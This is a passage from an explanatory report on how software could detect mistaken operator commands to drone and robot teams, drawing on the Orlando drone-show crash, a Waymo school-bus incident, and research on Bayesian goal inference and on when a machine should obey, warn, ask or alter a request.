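Reason and Norman's terms describe what happened in the operator's head, which software can't observe. Classifying errors by where the request departed from the operator's aim is more useful for software that checks requests. The table gives five possibilities, with examples from the twenty-drone search.

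| Where the link breaks | Example | Evidence a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | The operator types a search height of 20 metres instead of 200 | The usual range for that setting, or a second record of the right value |
| Omitted step | The operator draws a new search area but sends it to only 18 of the drones | The normal order of steps, and what each drone has received |
| False belief | The operator sends the drones to a valley that the hiker has left | The new sighting, and signs that the operator hasn't seen it |
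| Unstated condition | The operator calls the drones home by the shortest route, assuming that they will keep clear of a rescue helicopter | The helicopter's position, and what operators normally take for granted |
| Bad timing | The operator redirects the drones seconds before they finish scanning the last strip | The drones' progress, and a forecast of what the new order would interrupt |

Wrong entries are usually slips and omitted steps are usually lapses, but not always. An operator who types 20 because the mission plan has a misprint hasn't made a slip, but the number is still wrong, and the check that would catch a slip would catch it too.

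Wrong entries and omitted steps are the easiest mistakes to detect, because the evidence is often already in the system. A false belief is harder to detect because, even if the new sighting is in the system, the software must also infer whether the operator knows about it. An operator who has read the report of the sighting may still want the old valley searched, perhaps because the witness seemed unreliable.

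Unstated conditions are even harder, because the request and the system's records may not show that they exist. The OFFSET commander picked simulated drones by hand from a launch area that also held real ones, so that no real drone would take off near people. An order for "the nearest drones" would not have included that condition.

Sometimes the request is right and the robots carry it out wrongly. In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues describe robots that estimate their own positions poorly, so when the operator clicks on a point, each robot heads for a slightly different one. They call this an "intent mismatch", but it is not a mismatched request, because the order would have served the operator's aim if the robots had followed it. To correct the error, the machine would have to compare where the robots are going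 with where the operator sent them, rather than change the order.

### Orlando, December 2024

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew a holiday light show with 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, with one remote pilot in command. The drones were supposed to rise in even layers but didn't, and some collided and fell as they moved into their first picture. One flew at the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that he needed open-heart surgery.

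The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, soon described several faults in the set-up. According to its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and the centre of the show was slightly out of place. It also lists a show position rotated by 7 degrees and a geofence (a virtual boundary the drones must not cross) set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

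The NTSB has since concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the place where the drones stood, according to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news report from September. The centre in the software was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off. WDBO does not mention the unsent file, so either the investigators dropped it from their explanation or the news report left it out.

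WDBO also gives details of the other errors in the set-up:

- The wrong heading brought the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. A small angle can have a large effect at a distance: a turn of 7 degrees moves a point 150 metres from the centre by about 18 metres.
- When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The crew removed two drones before take-off because they weren't ready, but it is unclear whether these were the same two.
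- The company had cut its standard geofence buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre only twelve days earlier. The pilot's laptop still had the old setting, which left a smaller safety area.

The centre and the heading were wrong entries. Not updating the two drones was an omitted step, as was not sending the file, if that played a part. The old geofence setting could be a forgotten update if the pilot knew about the new standard, or a false belief if the pilot didn't.

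Software could have found most of these errors by comparing records. Drones parked on the ground can report their positions, and the middle of their grid should match the centre of the show. The number of drones with the new settings should match the number about to fly, and the geofence should match the company's standard. None of these checks requires inferring what the pilot wanted, since every light show needs its flight paths to start where the drones are. Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings, but has since added a check by a chief pilot or second in command.

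One pilot was responsible for 500 drones, but the NTSB's findings do not show that supervising so many caused the errors. The drones followed a program, so the pilot didn't have to attend to them one at a time. The wrong centre would have shifted a five-drone show by the same 5 metres. But the size of the fleet did make a collision more likely once the settings were wrong.

It may also have made the preparations more rushed. About five drones were not accepting their launch data, and the crew had all 500 on the network only about five minutes before the show. They then restarted the entire fleet. Sky Elements later proposed spending more time on site to reduce time pressure. Haste is therefore a plausible cause, but neither the preliminary report nor WDBO's account connects it to a particular wrong setting.

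After the collisions, the pilot judged it safer to let the remaining drones continue than to pause the show, which would have taken several steps and meant recovering drones in mid-air. The remaining drones finished and landed without another incident.

### Austin, January 2026

In an incident in Austin, Texas, the operator only had to give a one-word answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from 3 March, reconstructs the event from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires.

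The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were out. Nobody crashed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered.

The assistant had to tell the car whether it had to stay where it was, and there is no sign that the assistant wanted anything except to answer correctly. But the information the assistant gave was false, so even a perfect estimate of the assistant's aim would not have caught the error. A machine would have needed evidence about the bus to catch it.

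The car's cameras were one possible source of that evidence, but the car requested help because its software hadn't settled the question. A second assistant looking at the same pictures would have been a more independent check. Waymo has said its software can reject advice, but in this case the software acted on the answer.

The wording of the question may also have mattered, because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the assistant saw an ordinary bus, or a school bus with its lights off. Separate questions would have shown which fact the assistant had wrong. The assistant may also have seen other cars driving past and taken this as a sign that the bus was not loading. The NTSB has not given a reason for the answer, and its investigation was still open in March.

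The preliminary report does not show that the assistant was overloaded. It does not include how many cars the assistant was helping that morning or how long the assistant took to answer. An assistant helping only one car could have misread the same picture.

The cars' software was also a weak point. The Austin school district has reported several Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. On 12 January, however, the car stopped correctly, then moved because of the assistant's answer.

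### Requests that come too soon

A correct request can still do harm if the robots aren't ready for it. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, studied this problem in swarms that coordinate through local rules. They call the benefit of leaving such a swarm alone until it has settled "neglect benevolence". This idea contradicts the usual assumption behind neglect time, that a robot's work gets worse the longer the operator ignores it.

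In one simulation, an operator ordered 40 robots to move in a given direction, such as north. Each robot's estimate of its own heading was slightly wrong, so the robots fanned out at first. Every two seconds, each robot then turned to the average direction of itself and the neighbours it could sense, and robots that stayed in contact eventually moved the same way. An operator who sees the robots fanning out may be tempted to repeat the order, but each new order introduces new heading errors, and the averaging has to start again.

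Meanwhile the robots drift apart. They move at half a metre per second and can sense a neighbour up to 4 metres away. If two robots start side by side, 2 metres apart, and their directions differ by 60 degrees, the gap between them grows by half a metre every second. After four seconds they can no longer sense each other, unless the averaging turns them back first.

Twenty-one people used this swarm to look for 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use. Each person worked under three conditions: no delay, a 10-second delay in each direction on the radio link, and the same delay with a display that predicted where the robots would be. The table shows the averages. A higher connectivity score means that the links between neighbouring robots hold the swarm together more tightly.

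| Condition | Commands sent | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see what their last command had done, and the swarm held together better. This fits neglect benevolence, the idea that a swarm can do better if its operator waits before giving another command. But people with the delay and no prediction found fewer targets. They saw the swarm as it had been 10 seconds earlier, and their orders took another 10 seconds to arrive. A robot can travel 10 metres in those 20 seconds, so an order that suited what the operator saw could be wrong by the time it arrived.

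With the predictive display, people found almost as many targets as they did without any delay, and they used about a third fewer commands. This suggests many of the extra commands issued without the delay achieved little. But Walker and colleagues didn't instruct anyone to wait, so they can't separate the benefit of waiting from the other effects of a delay.

Nunnally and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a similar experiment, in which 25 people steered 30 simulated robots. They warned participants that a new command could break up the swarm if it came before the robots had agreed on a direction, but people who sent more commands had better-connected swarms. These people also tended to click on points close to the swarm. A nearby point presumably draws the robots back towards the middle, whereas a distant one sends them in roughly parallel directions and their errors then spread them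 apart.

The two experiments also measured connectivity differently. Walker and colleagues scored the whole swarm, but Nunnally and colleagues scored only the largest connected group, as long as it contained more than half of the robots. Robots outside that group would not have lowered the score, so frequent commands could have separated some robots from the swarm while the rest stayed closely connected. Timing mattered in both experiments, but the results don't support a rule that operators should always wait.

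To detect a badly timed command, software would have to determine whether the swarm has settled. The spread of the robots' directions is a good indication. In one condition of Nunnally and colleagues' experiment, people saw mainly a summary of the swarm, including this spread, and kept the swarm about as well connected as people who saw every robot. The software would also have to predict the new command's effect, since a small correction close to an unsettled swarm might pull it together, while a distant target might split it.

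### When the aim itself is unwise

An order can match the operator's aim and still be a bad idea. Suppose the Melbourne pilot had known the wind was over the limit and flown on anyway to avoid disappointing the crowd. The order and the loss of the drones would have been the same, but the order would have matched the pilot's aim of going ahead with the show despite the risk. In the real accident, the pilot didn't know about the wind, so the order to continue was based on a false belief.

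To detect a false belief, software would need signs that the pilot hadn't seen the wind speed, such as a record that the pilot never opened that part of the display. Detecting an unwise aim would require a standard independent of what the pilot wants, such as the manufacturer's wind limit or the law. Inferring the aim more accurately would not help, because software that inferred this pilot's aim perfectly and was designed only to carry it out would send the drones into the wind.

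## How can a machine infer what the operator wants?

Researchers often infer an operator's aim with Bayesian goal inference, which treats each request as evidence about the aim. Other methods compare the operator's actions with a list of expected tasks or with patterns in past behaviour. With any of these methods, a request usually counts as evidence that the operator wants what was requested, so the software needs strong evidence from elsewhere before it can treat the request as a possible mistake.

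### Bayesian goal inference

The software starts with a list of possible aims, such as searching cell B1 or cell B7 on a map. It gives each aim a prior, which is the aim's probability before the operator makes the request. The prior comes from context, such as the hiker's last known position, the areas drones have already searched and the operator's earlier messages.

The software also needs a likelihood, which is the probability that an operator with a given aim would make this particular request. It multiplies each aim's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total for all the aims so that the results add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each aim now that the request has arrived:

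P(aim | request) = P(request | aim) × P(aim) ÷ the sum of P(request | aim) × P(aim) over all aims

If the operator's real aim isn't on the list, the calculation can't find it, however good the evidence is.

### An order to search B7

Suppose an operator sends drones to B7 although the context favours B1. For simplicity, assume that B1 and B7 are the only cells the operator might intend, and that in 2% of entries the operator slips and enters the other one.

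If context gives B1 a prior probability of 0.90, the operator wants B1 in 900 of 1,000 such situations and mistakenly sends 18 of those orders to B7. In the other 100, the operator wants B7 and correctly sends 98 orders to it. B7 therefore receives 116 orders, 18 of which were meant for B1, so the posterior probability of B1 is about 0.16. Software that redirected every B7 order to B1 would be wrong in 98 of the 116 cases.

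The table shows how the result changes with the prior.

| Prior that the operator wants B1 | Posterior for B1 after an order to B7 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 |

A mistake becomes the more probable explanation only when the prior exceeds 0.98, the share of entries that are correct. The context must therefore be a better guide to the operator's aim than what the operator typed.

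To raise the prior from 0.90 to 0.99, the software would need further evidence that is 11 times as likely if the operator wants B1 as if they want B7. A message telling the ground team to meet the drones in B1 might be that strong. Software that counted two reports of the same sighting as separate evidence would set the prior too high. If it used 0.99 when the correct figure was 0.90, it would calculate a 67% chance of a mistake instead of 16%.

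The inference also depends on which slips are likely. If slips from B1 were spread evenly over the other 99 cells of a 100-cell map, only about one order in 5,000 meant for B1 would go to B7. With a prior of 0.99 for B1 and 0.01 for B7, the posterior for B1 after an order to B7 would then be 0.02 instead of 0.67. An order to B7 is more likely to be a mistake for B1 if operators copy cell names from handwritten notes, where a 1 can look like a 7.

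### How reliable is the operator?

The B7 example uses a fixed error rate, but researchers more often assume that an action becomes exponentially more probable the better it serves the person's aim. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, list more than a dozen earlier works that use this model. For a single request it is:

P(request | aim) = exp(β × value of the request) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all possible requests

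The value measures how well the request serves the aim. The rationality parameter, β, sets how consistently people choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β approaches infinity they always choose the best option.

Suppose the operator wants to send the drones to B1, which is worth 4 points, and sending them to B7 is worth 0. With β = 1, the operator sends them to B7 by mistake 1.8% of the time, close to the 2% in the example. With β = 0.5 the error rate is 12%, and with β = 2 it is 0.03%.

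*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for the exponential form. If a designer knows only that people's choices are good enough on average, the exponential model is the one that adds no assumptions about how they choose. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that this model was still the standard and that designers usually kept β fixed.

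The model suits considered choices better than slips. It implies that people rarely make very harmful errors, but a slip such as hitting the wrong key is no less likely when the consequences are severe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an alternative that assumes a constant probability of error, and the B7 example uses this alternative.

Ghosal and colleagues tested what happens when software uses the wrong β. Simulated people gave feedback about which routes they preferred on a grid, and the software tried to infer what they valued. When β overstated their rationality, the software became too confident and treated their errors as preferences. Understating it did less harm, so Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't measure β accurately to err on the low side. They recommend measuring β by giving people a few tasks with known aims and seeing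 how often they choose well.

The advice to err low on β may not suit software that checks an operator's requests. A low β keeps the estimate close to the prior, which is cautious if the prior treats all aims as equally likely, as it does in part of Ghosal and colleagues' argument. But if the prior strongly favours one aim, a low β gives the operator's order too little weight. With a prior of 0.90 for B1 and a true β of 1, the chance that an order to B7 is a mistake is about 14%, but software that assumed β = 0.5 would estimate 55%. Overestimating β makes the software underestimate the chance of a mistake. With a prior of 0.99 and the same true β, software that assumed β = 2 would estimate 3% instead of 64%.

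### Updating the estimate over time

An operator's aim can change, so the software has to keep revising its estimate. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* and tested it with four experienced operators. Each operator drove one simulated ground robot by hand towards places of interest, and the software had to infer which of three or five places they were heading for.

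The software starts with the same probability for every place. At each step it allows a 20% chance that the operator has changed their mind. With three places, a probability of 0.90 for one of them drops to 0.73 before any new evidence arrives, so the estimate can never become too firm to change. The software then rates a place as less probable the further the robot is pointing away from it and the longer the route to it. It measures the route around obstacles, because a place just behind a wall may be a long drive away.

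The operator can also click on the map to show where they are going. The software gives that place a probability of 0.95, then lowers it steadily to 0.35 over ten seconds. This helps when two places lie in the same direction, but the method is unsuitable for catching mistaken clicks, because an accidental click also gives the wrong place a probability of 0.95. To catch mistakes, the software would have to weigh each click against the context, as in the B7 example.

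### Mistaken plans and false beliefs

The exponential model treats every error as a poor choice of action, but people also make bad plans and misremember what they were trying to do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that software needs richer models of people's limited reasoning to infer what they want.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models a person who can temporarily confuse the goal with a similar one, plans only a few steps ahead, and sometimes carries out an action they didn't plan. It builds on *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), whose method infers goals even from plans that fail or require backtracking.

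In one experiment, 27 people watched animations of lettered blocks being stacked to spell one of five words, and guessed the intended word. When the blocks spelled "paer", people took it as a misspelling of "pear", and the new model also identified "pear" as the intended word. The exponential model favoured words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". An operator who enters map coordinates could make a similar error by swapping two digits. Software that accounts for this error could treat an order to cell 71 as a possible attempt at cell 17, even though the two cells are far apart on the map.

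In another experiment, 18 people watched a figure in a maze use up a key it would need later, which put the gem it wanted out of reach. People still recognised which gem it wanted, but the exponential model shifted towards a gem it could still reach. Across both experiments, the new model matched people's guesses best, though simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake. Alanqary and colleagues designed the animations to make particular mistakes stand out. The results show that the model resembles human judgement on simple puzzles, but they don't show that it would detect operators' errors, because no one was operating a robot.

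An operator may also act sensibly on a false belief. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a way to infer false beliefs about how a machine responds to its controls. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They tended to crash, as if they underestimated gravity. The software searched for game physics under which their play would have made sense, and found a version that ran more slowly than the real game. It then used that version to infer where a player expected the craft to go, and chose the thrusters that would take it there, which reduced crashes.

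The software needed tasks with a known goal to learn the false belief. It also treated the belief as fixed. That is reasonable for a person's understanding of the controls, but a rescue coordinator's belief about where a hiker is can change as soon as they read a new report.

Software can estimate a person's goal and changing beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula that assigns a probability to each combination of a goal and a history of beliefs. It then simplifies the formula by assuming that the person knows the true state of the world, so the simplified version leaves out the false beliefs that a check on requests would need to find.

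Suppose a new sighting places the hiker in the next valley, and 90% of coordinators would have read the report by now. Coordinators who haven't read it order a search of the old valley 95% of the time. Those who have read it still do so 5% of the time, perhaps because they distrust the witness. When a coordinator gives that order, the probability that they haven't read the report rises from 10% to 68%. But if the computer's log shows that they opened the report, and only 2% of people who open a report fail to take it in, the probability that they missed the news is only 28%. A record of what the operator has looked at can therefore be more informative than the order itself.

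### Comparing actions with expected tasks

Software can also infer an operator's aims from a description of the job, without assigning probabilities. OFMspert, a program from 1988, did this for operators managing the ground equipment that receives satellite data. The operators ran a simulation with 17 spacecraft, up to five of them in contact at once. *Operator Function Modeling* (Mitchell, 1990) describes how the program worked.

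The designers first broke the job down into functions, smaller tasks and individual actions. When something happened, such as an equipment failure, the program listed the operator's expected tasks, such as finding and connecting a replacement. It then linked each of the operator's actions to every current task the action could serve. If an action could serve none of them, the program put it on a list of unexplained actions and checked it again as more evidence arrived. When an event ended a task, the program could assess whether the operator had done what the task required.

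Mitchell's team compared the program's interpretations of 30 hours of logs from ten operators with an expert's interpretations. They also compared the program's interpretations of two other people's actions with the explanations those people gave aloud as they worked. The interpretations mostly agreed, especially for important commands. Many of the disagreements occurred when people were browsing or planning ahead, because the designers hadn't included those activities in the model.

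This approach is well suited to finding omitted steps. If a failure calls for a replacement and the operator hasn't connected one, the program can flag the missing step. It is less useful for catching wrong entries. Sending drones to search a cell is an expected task whether the cell is B1 or B7, so an order that mistakenly named B7 would still match the task. An unexplained action may also be sensible, as the browsing and planning showed.

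Later programs of this kind, called associate systems, use networks of probabilities to infer the operator's goals and then help the operator reach them. In *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, Schneider (2020) says the designers of these systems assume that operators want to work by the methods built into the network. He argues that researchers have concentrated on what operators intend to do and largely neglected how they want it done. For example, a program might correctly infer that the operator wants the drones to return home but miss the unstated wish to keep them clear of a rescue helicopter.

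### Learning from past behaviour

If nobody can describe the job in enough detail, software can learn patterns from records of people doing it. One tool is the hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person moves between states that nobody can observe directly. Each state makes some actions more likely than others and has its own probabilities for which state comes next. From a series of clicks, the software estimates the person's current state and what they are likely to do next.

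Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Supervised vs Unsupervised Learning for Operator State Modeling in Unmanned Vehicle Settings*, trained such models on about 3,500 recorded actions by 49 people. Each person supervised a mixed team of simulated aircraft and underwater vehicles for ten minutes. The best model had four states, one of which consisted mainly of checking the condition of medium-altitude aircraft. It fitted new data better than models trained on states the researchers had defined in advance. Boussemart and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably label an operator's true mental state, since a person sitting still could be solving a problem or thinking about something unrelated.

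The model can flag a series of actions that is improbable given how people usually behave. But it can't determine whether those actions are a mistake, and it misses mistakes that resemble normal behaviour. It records the type of vehicle and the kind of action, such as changing a destination, but not the destination itself. An order sending a vehicle to B7 would therefore be recorded the same way as an order sending it to B1.

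A classifier learns to infer an operator's aim from examples in which the aim is already known. In *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach to Operator Intent Recognition*, Tsagkournis, Panagopoulos and colleagues (2023) recorded someone driving a simulated robot to known places. They trained 50 decision trees on the robot's distance from each place, its direction and how fast it was approaching. Each tree votes for a place to estimate where the operator is heading on a new drive.

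On recordings of the four operators from Panagopoulos and colleagues' experiment, the classifier was right 95.6% of the time in the simplest scenario. With five places spread over a large area, it was right only 44.9% of the time, compared with 65% for the Bayesian method. The training drives covered only two maps, and the classifier used straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles. More varied training might narrow the gap.

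To check requests, a classifier would need records of what operators wanted as well as what they ordered. If it were trained on the assumption that every past order was correct, it would learn to accept common mistakes. It would also have trouble with rare but sensible orders, because its training data would contain few examples of them.

### What changes with many robots

Researchers have tried most of these methods with one robot or none. The number of possible aims grows much faster than the team. If each of 10 drones could be heading to any of three places, there are 59,049 possible combinations. With 100 drones, the number of combinations has 48 digits. Software can avoid this by estimating each drone's destination separately, which takes only 300 probabilities for 100 drones. But it then ignores links between the destinations, such as the operator wanting at least one drone in each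 place.

The software also has fewer actions to learn from for each robot. Participants in Boussemart and colleagues' experiment averaged about 71 recorded actions in ten minutes, which would be less than one action per robot if spread over 100 robots. Under supervisory control, the robots' movements are also weaker evidence of where the operator wants to go than when the operator drives by hand, because a robot that plans its own route moves in a direction that mainly reflects the planner's choices.

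Group orders leave the machine fewer aims to infer, because one play or search area may express a single aim for fifty drones. Orders to the rest of a group can also provide context. If an operator sends 19 drones to B1 and one to B7, the 19 matching orders are evidence that the other was a slip. But the operator may want that drone to relay radio signals from B7.

Operators of large robot teams also pursue several aims at once, such as searching one area while bringing drones home from another to recharge. OFMspert could link one action to several tasks, but it then had to wait for more evidence to tell which task the operator meant. Even with one robot, an aim can have several parts. *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (2025) warns that software tuned for picking up and placing one object can fail when the job has many steps. Its method keeps linked estimates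 of where the operator is driving the robot and what they want it to grasp.

If each robot estimates the operator's intent separately, their estimates may conflict. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes two robots that infer a person's current task from hand movements and tell each other what they are doing, but have no way to resolve such conflicts. A central computer could make one estimate for the whole team, but it would need data from every robot. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) lists limited bandwidth among the added difficulties of inferring an operator's aims for several robots together.

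Work on mixed teams is at an early stage. Maben, Jena and colleagues built a search-and-rescue simulator with one drone and one ground robot (*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, 2026). It records what the operator looks at, decides and does, and they sort these records into levels, from steering the robot to deciding what the mission is for. In their example, an operator steers around debris after deciding that stability matters more than speed. In September 2026 they were still developing the Bayesian method for inferring such aims from the records.

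### When an odd aim looks like an error

Sometimes a machine can't tell whether a person has an unusual aim or is making a mistake, however long it watches. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, give the example of an operator who stops a robot, which may be because the robot has finished its job or because it can't do it. The robot's progress might settle that case, but telling unusual aims from mistakes is harder in general.

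*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone never determines what a person wants. Behaviour depends on both a person's aim and how they turn aims into actions. If nothing is known about how they do this, any aim can explain any behaviour. An operator who always sends drones to B7 may want them there and enter it correctly, want them at B1 and enter B7 by mistake every time, or want to avoid B7 and always do the opposite of what would serve that aim. More observations don't help, because all three explanations predict the same orders.

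Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person has no aims and just acts as they do. Another is that their only aim is to perform the actions they perform, so they never make a mistake. It is also about as simple to suppose that the person wants the exact opposite of their real aim, and acts against what they want, as it is to give the sensible explanation.

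The proof applies to software that starts with no assumptions about how people make mistakes. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) points out that software can deduce a person's preferences from their behaviour if it also has a model of how their decisions depart from perfect rationality. In the B7 example, the 2% slip rate is that model, and the assumption that rescuers want to find the hiker further narrows the possible aims. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the software can't derive them from the orders alone. A designer has to obtain them separately, for example by giving operators practice tasks with known aims or by asking them afterwards what they meant.

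Even with good assumptions, some errors are easier to distinguish from unusual goals than others. Suppose the prior probability that the operator wants B1 is 0.99, and the operator enters B7 twice. If slips happen independently, that probability falls to 67% after the first entry and 4% after the second. Repetition is therefore good evidence against a slip, but not against a false belief, which could produce the same entry both times.

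## What should the machine do when a request looks wrong?

Suppose an operator orders twenty drones to search cell B7, and software infers from context a 16% chance that the operator meant B1. The table lists seven possible responses.

| Response | What happens after the order to B7 | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The drones fly to B7 | Mistakes that are improbable or cheap |
| Warn | The drones fly to B7, and a message points out the new sighting in B1 | Omitted steps, and false beliefs when a short detour does little harm |
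| Ask | The drones wait while the operator chooses between B1 and B7 | Slips and false beliefs with costly results |
| Delay | The drones finish their current strip, then fly to B7 | Bad timing |
| Take a reversible first step | The drones fly the part of the route that B1 and B7 share | Slips that the operator will soon notice |
| Alter the request | The drones fly to B1 | Slips that are almost certain |
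| Refuse | The drones stay where they are, and the software gives a reason | Dangerous or impossible orders |

Slips are the easiest mistakes to correct by asking, because the operator already knows the right answer. If the question names both cells, the operator should be able to answer it in seconds. For an omitted step, a reminder is usually enough. If the operator has sent a new search area to only 18 of the 20 drones, the software can list the other two and offer to update them. It shouldn't update them automatically, because the operator may have held them back on purpose.

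Asking "Are you sure?" is unlikely to expose a false belief, so the question has to include what the operator missed. When an order is badly timed, it may otherwise be fine, so the software only has to delay it. For example, if the drones are eight seconds from finishing a strip, the software can show a countdown and let the operator send them immediately if the matter is urgent.

The reversible first step follows a principle that Horvitz calls "doing less" in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He describes LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to put meetings in their calendar. When LookOut couldn't identify a meeting's day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user.

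A warning is most useful while the operator still has good alternatives. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a robot guiding a blind person who asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing they can't use safely. The robot can propose another route to the same destination before they turn, instead of refusing to go on when they reach the crossing.

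### When is asking worth the interruption?

A simple rule compares the expected costs of obeying, asking and altering the request. Let p be the chance that the request is wrong, L the loss if the drones do the wrong thing, and C the cost of asking. Assume for now that the operator's answer settles the matter, and that carrying out a mistaken request is exactly as bad as replacing a correct one. The expected costs are then:

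- obeying: pL
- asking: C
- altering the request without asking: (1 − p)L

Asking is better than obeying when pL exceeds C. The software should alter the request silently only when (1 − p)L is smaller than both C and pL. The table shows the results for L = 100 and C = 5.

| p | Obey | Ask | Alter silently | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 5 | 98 | Obey |
| 0.16 | 16 | 5 | 84 | Ask |
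| 0.98 | 98 | 5 | 2 | Alter silently |

With these values, asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.05 and 0.95. LookOut also used two thresholds on the probability that the user wanted help. It did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and opened the calendar by itself above the upper one.

In practice, replacing a correct order and obeying a mistaken one rarely do equal harm. Suppose a correct order for B7 would mean that someone there is in immediate danger, so replacing it would carry a loss of 1,000. At p = 0.98, altering the request has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, compared with 5 for asking. Silent alteration is better than asking only above p = 0.995. It also leaves the operator believing that the drones are in B7, which could cause further mistakes. If obeying a mistaken order would carry a loss of only 20, because the drones could turn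 round, asking is better than obeying only above p = 0.25.

In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) describes a program that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. Under the program's penalties, if an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it only when the chance that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. If the instruction is either clear or something the robot can't do, the threshold is 67%.

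Derner tested the program on written instructions, using three small language models and no physical robots. The program executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions its average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods, although it ran the language model eleven times per decision instead of once. But the program sorts instructions into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. A mistaken order to search B7 is clear, feasible and safe, so the program would have no basis for questioning it.

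Questions are also more disruptive at some times than at others. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should then need stronger evidence before offering help. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that treats interruptions as most disruptive just after it has asked a question, and then as steadily less disruptive until they reach a minimum level.

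The number of drones an order covers also matters. If each drone in the wrong cell carries a penalty of 5, a mistaken order to twenty drones carries a penalty of 100. When the chance of a mistake is p = 0.16 and the penalty for asking is C = 5, the software should obey an order to one drone but ask about an order to twenty, because one question covers all twenty. An operator who directs a hundred drones individually could face a hundred separate questions.

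### When the answer doesn't settle the matter

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied how such a rule performs when the person's answers are unreliable. They simulated one robot arm that had failed at a task and could either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person for the cause. In penalty points, a correct repair counted 1, a wrong repair added 10, and a question counted 3. The person was simulated too, by a script that named the right cause 80% of the time, gave an unhelpful reply 15% and named a wrong cause 5%.

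With these answers, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. If the answers were perfect, the threshold would be 70%, because a more reliable answerer is worth consulting more often. Pathak and Krishna also tested six AI models that work with images and text. The models asked questions about as often when each question cost four times as much, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and explicit costs.

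When the machine questions a mismatched request, the reliability of the operator's answer depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose "Are you sure you want B7?" exposes 90% of slips but only 20% of false beliefs. At p = 0.16 and L = 100, asking prevents an expected loss of 14.4 if the possible mistake is a slip, but only 3.2 if it is a false belief, which is less than the loss of 5 from asking. A question that includes the new sighting might expose 80% of false beliefs and prevent an expected loss of 12.8.

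A question is also wasted if no answer would change what the robots do next. If the hiker could be in either of two caves and the drones must fly up the same valley to reach both, the software doesn't yet need to ask which one the operator means. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes a rule that accounts for this by comparing the best decision available now with the best one expected after each possible answer. The program asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

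### Most alerts about rare errors are false

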